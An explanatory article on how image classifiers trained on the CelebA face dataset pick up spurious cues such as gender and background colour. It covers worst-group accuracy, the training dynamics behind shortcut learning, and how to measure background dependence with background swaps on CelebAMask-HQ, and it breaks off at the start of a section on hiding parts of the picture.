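# Spurious background features and domain generalisation in image classifiers trained on CelebA

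## What are CelebA, spurious features and domain generalisation?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that learns from many labelled examples to assign labels to pictures. Training favours any regularity that helps to predict the label, even if it is unrelated to what the label means. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained to recognise pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease. Such a cue is called a spurious feature, or shortcut. It works while new pictures resemble the training examples, but fails when the cue no longer predicts the label.

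Much of the research on spurious features in photographs of people uses CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits. The background of a portrait, and its colour in particular, is a plausible spurious feature. It is hard to establish whether classifiers trained on CelebA depend on it, because the standard experiment on the dataset concerns a different feature, the person's gender.

### The photographs and their labels

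CelebA (CelebFaces Attributes) contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people. Each image has 40 yes/no labels, called attributes, and the positions of five facial landmarks (MMLAB, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*). MMLAB, a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, distributes the collection for non-commercial research. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, built it to train networks that locate a face and then describe it. They took the images from an older set called CelebFaces, and a professional labelling company supplied the labels. They divided the collection by person, with the first 8,000 people for training and 1,000 for each of the two remaining parts, so nobody in the test images appears in the training images. The official split has 162,770 training images, 19,867 validation images (for choosing settings) and 19,962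 test images.

CelebA's 40 attributes range from "Eyeglasses" to "Attractive". *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classifies 16 as objective, 14 as semi-subjective and 10 as subjective, based on how much they depend on the observer. "Blond_Hair" is in the semi-subjective group because people disagree about where blond ends and light brown begins. All the attributes describe the person except "Blurry", which describes the picture. None describes the background, so CelebA's labels can't be used to sort its images by background.

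Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, point out that the "Male" label records how someone classified a person from appearance, and is not evidence of the person's biological sex or gender identity. "Men" and "women" in statements about CelebA are shorthand for this perceived category. Park and He add that CelebA's documentation gives little information about who assigned the labels or how ambiguous cases were settled. *Fairness GAN* (2018) repeats a description of the annotators as 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the labels are also inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

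CelebA comes in two versions, the raw images and a set of aligned, cropped faces. Researchers usually train attribute classifiers on the crops, which measure 178 by 218 pixels. The alignment uses landmark points to give every face roughly the same position and size. Face, hair and shoulders then fill most of the frame, and the background (every pixel that isn't part of the person or what they wear) shrinks to a strip around the head. This limits how much a classifier could learn from the background, but the classifier could still use it, since a strip covering only a tenth of the crop would have almost 4,000 pixels.

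Measuring anything about that strip requires locating it, and the CelebAMask-HQ masks make this possible for part of CelebA. In *MaskGAN*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2019) had annotators draw the regions of each image by hand, at 512 by 512 pixels, for the 30,000 high-resolution images of CelebA-HQ, a selection from CelebA. The 19 classes include skin, hair, hat, earring, neck and clothing, so background here means whatever lies outside the regions of the person and the clothing. Annotators refined the masks over several rounds. Where something partly covered a facial component, they inferred and marked the hidden portion, so an object in front of a face may fall inside a facial region. The masks cover about 15% of CelebA, and these images may not be typical of the rest because CelebA-HQ is a selection of high-resolution pictures.

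### Core and spurious features

A core feature is a property of the image that determines the label, such as hair colour for the label "blond". A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it, as gender is correlated with blond hair in CelebA. Ye and colleagues formally define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label and occurs together with more than one label. The term "non-predictive" is a little unfortunate, since a spurious feature does predict the label in the training data, which is what makes it a problem. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a better description in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, where they call such attributes not causal for the label but potentially related to it.

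*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of a small artificial model to illustrate the difference between core and spurious features. The label *y* is either +1 or −1. The core feature is a number drawn close to *y*. The spurious feature is a number drawn close to a second quantity *a*, also +1 or −1, and then multiplied by five. In the training data *a* equals *y* with probability 0.9, and in the new environment with probability 0.5. Predicting *y* from the sign of the spurious feature is therefore right about 90% of the time in training but only about half the time in the new environment, which is no better than chance. Predicting *y* from the sign of the core feature is almost always right in both.

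### The blond-hair task

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned CelebA into a test for spurious features. The classifier has to predict "Blond_Hair", and "Male" serves as the spurious feature. The two together divide the images into four groups, a group being all images that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. The task is still in regular use in 2026. *ExMap* (2024) lists the size of each group in the three parts of the official split:

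| Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 | 180 |

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the parameters θ of the network that minimise the average loss ℓ, a measure of error, over the *n* training images:

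$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This average weights every image equally, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 images. A classifier that gets every blond man wrong and everything else right has an average accuracy of 161,383/162,770, or 99.1%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%.

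Real classifiers are less extreme but show the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, by ERM with ordinary settings. Its test accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst group, blond men, where it classified 74 of 180 images correctly. With so few images, sampling noise alone has a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points at that level of accuracy, so a gap of two or three points between two methods on this group means little.

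The link between gender and hair colour is also lopsided. In the training set, 98% of men are not blond, so "man" is strong evidence for "not blond", but only 24% of women are blond, so "woman" is poor evidence for "blond". *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes the same pattern by hair colour, noting that non-blond images are plentiful for both genders, while most blond ones show women.

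Gender alone is therefore no use for this task. Calling every woman blond and every man non-blond is right for 55% of the training images, while calling everybody non-blond is right for 85%, and no rule based on gender alone does better. Gender helps only when the appearance of the hair leaves some doubt. If hair of a given appearance is equally good evidence of blondness on a man and on a woman, that evidence must favour "blond" by about 3 to 1 for "blond" to be the better guess for a woman, because there are 3.1 non-blond women for every blond one. For a man, it must favour "blond" by about 48 to 1. A classifier trained to maximise average accuracy on CelebA is thus right, by that standard, to require much stronger evidence from a man's hair, but this makes it more likely to misclassify blond men.

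Some researchers have altered the task for this reason. *HSFM* (2026) includes a variant with 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men and only 100 images each of blond men and non-blond women. Gender alone predicts hair colour correctly for 98% of these training images, and it does so equally well for women and men. Results on this variant are hard to compare with results on the original task, even though both are called CelebA and both have gender as the spurious feature.

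### Domains and domain generalisation

A domain is a source of images with its own distribution, such as one dataset or one way of taking photographs. CelebA is a domain of pictures by professional photographers. Liu and colleagues also collected MobileFaces, a set of 3,876 face images that ordinary people had taken with mobile phones, to check whether their face locator still worked on pictures from a different source. Researchers can also divide CelebA itself into domains. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) splits it by the "Young" label and, for the blond-hair task, trains only on people not labelled young.

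Domain generalisation means training on one or more domains so that accuracy holds in a domain never seen in training. It is stricter than domain adaptation, where the target domain is known beforehand. For example, a blond-hair classifier might be trained only on CelebA but have to work on phone pictures.

Yi and colleagues remark that one can treat images with different values of the spurious feature as coming from different domains, with pictures of men as one domain and pictures of women as another. More generally, a new domain may contain the same four groups in different proportions. If the classifier's accuracy on group *g* is $A_g$ and the group's share of the new domain is $q_g$, overall accuracy there is $\sum_g q_g A_g$. This weighted average can never fall below the smallest $A_g$, the worst-group accuracy. The accuracy of the imaginary classifier that fails only on blond men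 would drop from 99.1% to 75% in a domain where the four groups are equally common, and to 50% where blond men make up half the pictures.

Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy in any domain that changes only the proportions of the groups. Such a change in how strongly a feature goes with the label is called a correlation shift. The bound is not guaranteed under a diversity shift, in which the new domain has feature values that were absent from training. For example, blond men in phone pictures taken in bad light and at odd angles may be harder to classify than the blond men in CelebA, and we cannot determine how much harder from accuracy on CelebA's test set.

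### Parts of the picture and attributes of the person

Gender and background could both be spurious features in CelebA, but the background, unlike gender, is a distinct region of the image. An experimenter can mark its pixels with a mask and paint over them, or perform a background swap by pasting the foreground of one image onto the background of another. Neither change alters the person.

Gender, as recorded by the "Male" label, is an attribute of the person, and its visible signs appear throughout the picture. Park and He found that the label has a correlation of −0.79 with "Wearing_Lipstick" and −0.67 with "Heavy_Makeup" across the collection. Some of the signs lie in the same pixels as the core feature, hair colour. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) reports from inspection of the images that short hair occurs more often with non-blond colours, and it finds wavy hair on 46% of blond people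 and 29% of the others. A mask cannot remove the signs of gender and leave the hair untouched, so experiments on gender have to compare groups.

The blond-hair task measures dependence on an attribute of this second kind. Low accuracy on blond men shows that the classifier uses something correlated with "Male", but not where in the image it appears. A classifier could ignore the background and still fail on blond men. It could also rely on background colour and do equally well on men and women if the colours behind them are similar, and worst-group accuracy on the standard groups would not reveal this.

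The standard test for backgrounds is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built for the same study by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or land. The background is the spurious feature by construction, since 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. A rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of the 4,795 training images, whereas a rule that uses only gender in CelebA does no better than always answering "not blond". The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 training images. The same ERM procedure that scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group scored 60.0% on the worst group in Waterbirds, against 97.3% on average.

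## Why do image classifiers learn background cues?

In Waterbirds, a classifier that used only the bird could make fewer training errors than one that used only the background, yet ordinary training (ERM) produces classifiers that depend partly on the background. The usual explanation is that a network first learns the features that are easy to compute. Once these are enough to classify most of the training images correctly, little error remains to drive the learning of other features.

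### How the average loss favours an easy cue

For a task with two labels, a network turns each image into a score *f(x)*, and the sign of the score gives the prediction. With the label *y* written as +1 or −1, the margin *m = y f(x)* is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the network's confidence. The standard loss for one image is log(1 + e^(−m)). Gradient descent lowers the average of these losses by changing the parameters in small steps, and the weight of each image in a step is

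$$-\frac{d\ell}{dm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

This weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 0.95 at a margin of −3. Images that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore have almost no influence on what it learns next.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, give an artificial example in which each input is a list of 300 numbers. The first is a shortcut of size 10 that has the same sign as the label 90% of the time. The second is the core feature, which always equals the label (1 or −1), and the other 298 are random noise. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. In the first step of training, the shortcut's weight grows in proportion to 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8, and the core feature's weight in proportion to 1.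 Because the shortcut is also ten times as large as the core feature, its contribution to the score grows 80 times as fast. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition of the same form for a linearised model of a neural network. The spurious feature is learned faster at the start if β^s(2α − 1) > β^c, where β^s and β^c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label.

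Learning the shortcut then reduces the pressure to learn anything else. Suppose a classifier uses only a cue that is right on 95% of the training images, as the background is in Waterbirds. Its loss is lowest when the margin is about 2.9 on those images and −2.9 on the other 5%. At that point, the average gradient on a core feature's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.095, and half of what remains comes from the 5% of images that contradict the cue.

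*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved a version of it for the standard loss, in which strengthening one feature lowers the trained network's final response to another. It also tested a penalty on large outputs as a remedy, which stops the margins from growing so large that the images lose their influence on training. On CelebA's blond-hair task, where the spurious feature is gender, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The gain fits this explanation, but the experimenters tuned the penalty separately for each hair colour, so part of it may come from correcting the imbalance between blond and non-blond images.

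The few images that contradict the cue still have large weights, but a network can fit them by memorising them instead of learning the core feature. Puli and colleagues trained their linear classifier on 1,000 examples, of which about 100 contradicted the shortcut. It reached 100% training accuracy, but on new examples its accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not. The classifier had fitted the exceptions through their noise, which differs from example to example. Weights that match the noise of the 100 exceptions raise their margins in proportion to the number of noise dimensions *d*, but change the other examples' margins only in proportion to √*d*. On data of this kind, gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that classify every example with a margin of at least 1. Puli and colleagues prove that when the shortcut is large,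 the exceptions few and the noise dimensions numerous, these weights rely more on the shortcut than on the core feature. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer parameters than training examples.

Puli and colleagues give CelebA hair colour as an example of a core feature that determines the label perfectly. That is only roughly true, because gender helps to predict the label when the hair is ambiguous. The bias towards easy features is therefore probably not the only reason classifiers trained on CelebA use gender.

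LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, extend the argument to a network with a hidden layer. The label depends on whether two inputs differ (the core feature), and neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the shortcut, usually agrees with the label. The network's weight on the shortcut grows exponentially at first, and the large margins this creates then suppress the core feature. As the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and to 0% on the rest, even with enough data to learn the core feature if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires the share of examples that don't fit the shortcut to shrink towards zero. They also have preliminary evidence that, when this share is fixed, the network eventually learns the core feature but keeps the shortcut.

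### Why background colour is an easy cue

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated images that each contained a circle and a square in random positions, with the colour of each shape helping to predict the label. The square was the core feature and the circle the shortcut. They then measured how much more a ResNet-18, a small image network, relied on the circle than a statistically optimal classifier would. When the two shapes were equally predictive, this excess reliance grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network over-relied on it even if it was less predictive. Both cues were colours, so the difference in availability came from the area each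 shape covered.

A background covers a large area, and a network can read its colour at any position. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, so its first layer can detect a colour wherever it occurs, and later layers only have to average the result. Averaging over thousands of background pixels also removes most of the noise. To recognise a smile, by contrast, a network must find the mouth and compare the positions of several points. *Position* (2026) summarises earlier findings that networks learn differences between class averages first and more complicated statistics later. A difference in average background colour between two labels is the kind they learn first. *Position* also raises the possibility that the real bias is towards patterns that occur often in the data, which tend to be simple. Background colour would not easily distinguish a bias towards simple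 patterns from one towards common patterns, because it is simple and can also be common.

Area is a weaker explanation for CelebA's aligned crops, where the background is only a strip around the head, but the explanations based on simplicity and position still hold. The training algorithm also affects which cues a classifier learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to images of handwritten digits and compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, with Muon, a newer one that learns different features at more even speeds. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

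### Experiments with competing cues

Researchers had observed this bias towards easy features before most of the theory existed. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features predicted the label and differed only in complexity. A single threshold on the simple feature separated the labels. Along the complex features, called slabs, the labels alternated across five or seven bands, so a classifier needed several thresholds. To find which features a trained network used, they shuffled one feature among the examples, which broke its link with the label. If accuracy fell to 50%, the network depended entirely on that feature, and if accuracy didn't change, the network ignored it.

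Shah and colleagues found that neural networks relied only on the simplest feature, even when there were 249 complex ones. In one test, the simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, and each complex feature always did. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95%, although the same networks reached 100% when it was absent.

"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" reports that networks can ignore a useful feature when a simpler one also predicts the label. Each image in its MNIST-CIFAR dataset had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph of a vehicle below it. A zero always came with a car, and a one always came with a truck. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and shuffling the photographs had no effect on their outputs. One of these networks could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy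 when trained on the photographs alone. Training several networks together, or training on deliberately perturbed images, did not remove the bias towards the simpler feature on the paper's datasets.

Later work suggests that these networks still learned the harder feature to some extent. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the same task and found that the strongest components inside the trained networks respond to the vehicle half. This agrees with *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), which found that ERM learns core features as well as spurious ones.

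Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, made cues such as colour, size and shape equally predictive of the label and measured which one a network used. For example, every training image labelled 1 might show a small red triangle, and every image labelled 2 a medium-sized green square. The test images mix the cues, as in a small green square, so the network's answers show which cue it follows. They ran the test on drawings of simple shapes and on the face photographs in UTKFace, with three types of network and ten random starting points.

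On the drawings, all three types of network relied overwhelmingly on colour, and two performed at chance on every other cue. To explain this, Scimeca and colleagues measured how many parameters a network needed to learn each cue on its own. Learning colour took about 1,200, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000, which closely matches the order in which the networks favoured the cues. On the faces, the networks relied most on the ethnicity label, then gender, then age, though none of the three fully accounted for their accuracy.

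These experiments support the claim that colour is an easy cue, but they don't test backgrounds. The drawings showed coloured objects on a black background, and the UTKFace images were close crops of faces.

### When networks abandon a shortcut

The bias towards simple features need not last throughout training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a more complex rule takes longer to describe but leaves fewer labels to explain separately. A simple shortcut gives the shortest total description when there are few examples, but with more examples a complex feature can shorten the description of the labels by enough to make up for its own longer description. Neural networks followed this sequence on a partly artificial benchmark. More data can therefore help by ruling out simple shortcuts, but it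 can hurt if the complex feature is unreliable in a new setting.

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that the change depends on weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. They assume that a network can fit the training data either with a shortcut, which requires large weights, or with the core features, which require smaller ones. Let *V* be the sum of the squared parameters. Weight decay of strength λ with step size η multiplies *V* by about (1 − ηλ) at each step, so the time it takes to shrink from the shortcut solution to the core solution is about

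$$T \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{shortcut}}}{V_{\text{core}}}$$

The theory predicts that a network trained with weak weight decay keeps using the shortcut, one with moderate decay stops using it after a delay, and one with strong decay learns poorly. Its central assumption is that the shortcut solution has larger weights, but a later remark in the paper states the opposite.

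Their main image experiment uses a cue that resembles a CelebA background. They put a coloured border around small photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten kinds of object, and gave each class its own colour. When the border colour matched the class in half of the training images, the network's accuracy on test images without borders was 78.2%. Accuracy fell to 58.5% when the colour matched in 95% of the training images, and to 10.2%, no better than chance, when it always matched.

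The results for weight decay are less clear. With a small network, accuracy without borders was 58–69% for weak decay and 55–58% for moderate decay, so decay did not help. A ResNet-18 was most accurate with moderate decay, at 78.1%, compared with 73.9% for weak decay and 74.7% for strong decay. But these were single runs, and accuracy across four runs of the small network had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The predicted delay also did not match the measurements.

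On CelebA, Truong and Truong used the label "Smiling" with blond hair as the spurious feature, so the result does not concern gender or background. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% with weak weight decay to 88.0% with moderate decay and 87.0% with strong decay, and the classifier did not clearly switch from one feature to another. It may have relied little on blond hair to begin with, because average accuracy with weak decay was 90.9%, less than two points above the worst group. On Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 10% at every decay strength. Truong and Truong attribute both failures to the lack of a clean difference in weight size between the two kinds of solution. Their theory therefore gives little reason to expect weight decay alone to remove dependence on a natural background.

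### Generative classifiers as a test of the explanation

If a classifier stops learning core features because a shortcut has already reduced the loss, a training objective that the shortcut cannot satisfy should make it depend less on the shortcut. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this idea in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. An ordinary classifier learns *p(y | x)*, the probability of a label given the image. A generative classifier learns *p(x | y)*, the probability of the whole image given the label, and uses Bayes' rule to choose the label with the largest *p(x | y) p(y)*.

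Li and colleagues classify images with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. They add noise to a photograph, have the model remove it once given the label "blond" and once given "not blond", and choose the label that gives the smaller error. The model can't remove the noise well using background colour alone, because it must also reconstruct the face and the hair.

They trained every model from scratch and compared the generative classifier with ERM and with a class-balanced method, which samples the two labels equally often. Average accuracy here refers to images with the same mixture of groups as the training data:

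| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.8% | 32.2% | 92.4% | 50.5% |
| Class-balanced | 90.8% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 68.9% |
| Generative | 96.8% | 79.4% | 91.2% | 69.4% |

The generative classifier brings a large improvement on Waterbirds, where the spurious feature is the background, and balancing the labels does not reproduce it. On CelebA, where the spurious feature is gender, the generative classifier is only half a point better than class balancing. That difference is well within the sampling noise, because the CelebA test set has only 180 blond men.

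Li and colleagues also checked the proposed mechanism by measuring the gradient from each training example. The gradient from majority examples soon vanished for an ordinary classifier but stayed roughly constant for the generative one. They measured this on a dataset of online comments, so it is indirect evidence about images. The generative image model had 395 million parameters, against 26 million for a ResNet-50, but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds.

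A generative classifier still needs a consistent core feature. On an artificial dataset, Li and colleagues found that a simple generative method did not rely on the shortcut when the core feature varied little within each class. When they made the core feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one.

### When the core feature is easier to learn

Classifiers trained with ERM do not always rely mainly on the spurious part of an image. MaskTune, a method for removing shortcuts, assumes that they do and hides the regions that matter most to the trained classifier. *Decompose-and-Compose* found that this assumption is often wrong. It applied xGradCAM, which scores each pixel by its influence on the prediction, to ERM classifiers on two datasets. In Waterbirds, the average score was higher for the bird than for the background. In Dominoes, which pairs a photograph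 with a handwritten digit, it was higher for the digit, the spurious part. In both datasets, the difference was greatest for images with a low loss.

*Decompose-and-Compose* explains this by how easily the label can be predicted from each part across the whole dataset. In Waterbirds, the bird always agrees with the label and the background does not, so the bird can be the better cue overall, while a digit is much easier to recognise than the object in a photograph. The background still affects predictions on Waterbirds, as the low worst-group accuracy of ERM shows. The scores are averages per pixel, so a large background could have a lower average score and still have a considerable total influence.

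The same reasoning suggests that the background may matter more for some CelebA attributes than for others. Hair colour covers a large area, so in the blond-hair task it is almost as easy to compute as the background colour. A smile is a small change of shape, so a background colour correlated with smiling would have a greater advantage over it. This is an inference from results on birds and digits, and only an experiment that changes the backgrounds of CelebA images could confirm it.

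## How can one measure a classifier's dependence on the background?

The pixel scores in *Decompose-and-Compose* don't show what a classifier would do with a different background. The direct test is to perform a background swap and see whether the prediction changes. If *x* is the image, *b* the new background and *m* a mask that equals 1 on the foreground and 0 elsewhere, the new image is

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot b$$

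where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Swapped images can also serve as training data, as in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), but in a test the classifier stays unchanged.

### The background gap

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built the standard version of this test. They sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle, and used an automatic method to cut out the objects. In the test set Mixed-Same, each object has the background of a random image from its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from an image of a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy:

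$$\text{background gap} = A_{\text{Mixed-Same}} - A_{\text{Mixed-Rand}}$$

Cutting and pasting can lower accuracy by itself, but it affects both sets. The background agrees with the label only in Mixed-Same, so the gap isolates the effect of that agreement. Two copies of a ResNet-50 show why this control matters, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on the images of the nine classes:

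| Training images | Original photographs | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

The second network depends on the background more than twice as much as the first, as measured by the gap, even though their accuracy drops by similar amounts (19.9 and 20.7 points) between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand. The gap was 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for five trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain this difference, since neither finer classes nor more images reduced the gap by much.

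The gap is an average over random backgrounds, and a background chosen to mislead causes far more errors. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. This is a worst case, because one misleading background among many is enough. The most misleading insect background made the classifier label about half of the other objects as insects. By contrast, only about 3% of the original photographs had a background that misled a classifier that otherwise recognised the object correctly.

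Xiao and colleagues also report that about 35% of the images need their background, meaning that a classifier gets the original photograph right but the same object on a random background wrong. Cutting and pasting accounts for part of that figure. The classifier's accuracy fell 12 points, from 86.0% on the original photographs to 73.8% on Mixed-Same, where the background still matched the label, and another 20 points to 53.6% on Mixed-Rand.

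*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) tests classifiers on backgrounds that are harder than average but easier than the worst one for each image. Li cut eight kinds of object out of everyday photographs and used 20 classifiers to find which assignment of eight backgrounds to these objects lowered accuracy most. On new photographs, 14 other classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy with random assignments and 43.7% with this one. Some combinations of object and background are therefore hard for many classifiers, though two of them, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, caused most of the drop.

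### Running the test on CelebAMask-HQ

All these results concern objects. The hand-drawn masks of CelebAMask-HQ allow the same test on faces from CelebA, in six steps:

1. Choose the attribute. "Smiling" is a better first choice than "Blond_Hair", because the mouth is far from the edge of the person and a smile is harder to compute than a background colour.
2. Choose the test pictures. The classifier will have seen many of the 30,000 masked pictures in training. Keeping only those in the official test part leaves about 3,000, if the selection is spread evenly over the split. That is plenty for "Smiling" but would include only about 27 blond men. Take equal numbers of each label, and crop and resize the pictures to match the ones the classifier was trained on.
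3. Cut out the person, which means every mask class except class 0, the background. Simplified versions of the masks can be wrong for this purpose. The eight-class version in *GANORCON* (2021) counts the neck and clothing as background.
4. Prepare the new backgrounds. Remove the person from each donor picture and fill the hole. Xiao and colleagues filled it with copies of a strip of the surrounding background. They avoided neural networks for this because a network may paint in something that goes with the class, such as an insect on a flower.
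5. Make several versions of each test picture. Paste the person back onto their own background, then onto a background from a picture with the same label, and then onto one from a picture with the other label. A second background with the same label serves as a control.
6. Compute the gap and the share of predictions that flip between versions.

The gap needs an adjustment for a task with two labels. If the test chooses the donor's label at random from *K* equally likely labels, the donor shares the person's label with probability 1/*K*, and so

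$$\text{background gap} = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)\left(A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{other}}\right)$$

where A_same and A_other are the accuracies with backgrounds from the same label and from other labels. The factor is 8/9 for nine classes but only 1/2 for two. A gap of 5 points on "Smiling" therefore corresponds to a larger effect than a gap of 5 points on ImageNet-9, and A_same − A_other is the fairer number to compare.

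The choice of donors also matters on the blond-hair task. Almost all blond people in CelebA are women, so if men and women are photographed against different backgrounds, backgrounds taken from blond people will mostly be typical of women's pictures. A gap could then reflect a link between background and gender. Choosing donors with the same "Male" label as the person avoids this.

### A worked example

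The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a classifier for "Smiling" gives these results on 1,000 test pictures, half of them showing a smile:

| Version of the 1,000 pictures | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 920 |
| Person pasted back onto their own background | 912 |
| Background from a picture with the same label | 900 |
| Background from a picture with the other label | 840 |

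Random labels would give an accuracy of 87.0%, halfway between A_same (90.0%) and A_other (84.0%), so the background gap is 3.0 points. The direct difference A_same − A_other is 6.0 points.

Suppose that when the other-label background replaces the same-label one, 85 predictions change from right to wrong and 25 change from wrong to right. The net loss is 60, which matches the table, but 110 predictions, or 11.0%, have flipped, because the change in accuracy leaves out flips that cancel out. Suppose also that 5.0% of predictions flip between the two backgrounds with the same label. Roughly half of the 11.0% then reflects sensitivity to any change of background, and the rest depends on the label the background came from.

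The standard error of the net loss is about √(110 − 60²/1000) ≈ 10 pictures, or one percentage point, so a loss of 6 points would be much larger than the sampling error. This treats the pictures as independent, but CelebA has about 20 pictures per person, so it is safer to estimate the error by resampling whole people. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) similarly resampled birds in Waterbirds, because each bird appeared in four of their test images.

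Sahoo and colleagues also found that swapping the background on Waterbirds changed the margin (the difference between the two highest label scores) of models that match images with text. Scores are therefore worth recording as well as predictions. A background can bring a smiling face close to the threshold without changing the prediction, and slightly blurring the picture might then change it.

A classifier can depend on the background even if the gap is zero. If it treats blue backgrounds as evidence of a smile, but blue is equally common behind smiling and serious people in the test pictures, same-label and other-label backgrounds will do equal harm. To test colour directly, one can paste every person onto the same series of plain colours and record how the share of "smiling" predictions changes. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports a similar test on pictures of objects,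 in which changing the background colour lowered the accuracy of a classifier built from a diffusion model from 91.4% to 76.8%, while a model that matches images with text stayed at 92.0%. Generative classifiers did better than ordinary ones on the backgrounds of Waterbirds, but that advantage may not extend to every generative classifier or every kind of background.

### Leaking hair and pasted edges

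Hair borders the background, so small errors in the masks can distort the test, especially on the blond-hair task. If a donor's mask is too tight, strands of the donor's hair remain in the background. When the donor is blond, a classifier that responds to those strands is using the core feature, but the test counts this as dependence on the background. If the mask of the person in the test picture is too loose, it includes a rim of the old background, which makes the classifier look less dependent on the background than it is.

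Each mask pixel covers a two-by-two block of picture pixels, and no hand-drawn outline can follow every strand of hair. One can check whether hair affects the result by widening the donor's mask a few pixels at a time and repeating the test after each step. If the gap shrinks each time, some of it probably came from hair.

Pasted edges are a different problem because the classifier never saw them in training. Li checked for this by pasting each object back onto its own photograph and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800. Of 20 classifiers, 18 passed on the first set of photographs and 14 on the new set, so the effect is common enough to matter. The check compares only totals, so a classifier that lost 40 correct answers and gained 40 others would pass.

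Comparing two pasted versions of an image removes the effect of the cut edges only if the edges are equally visible in both. Blond hair cut from a pale background keeps a light rim that stands out on a dark background but not on another pale one. If the backgrounds behind blond and non-blond people differ in brightness, the rim will be more visible on a background from the other class, and the edges will cause part of the gap between the two versions.

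### Hiding part of the picture

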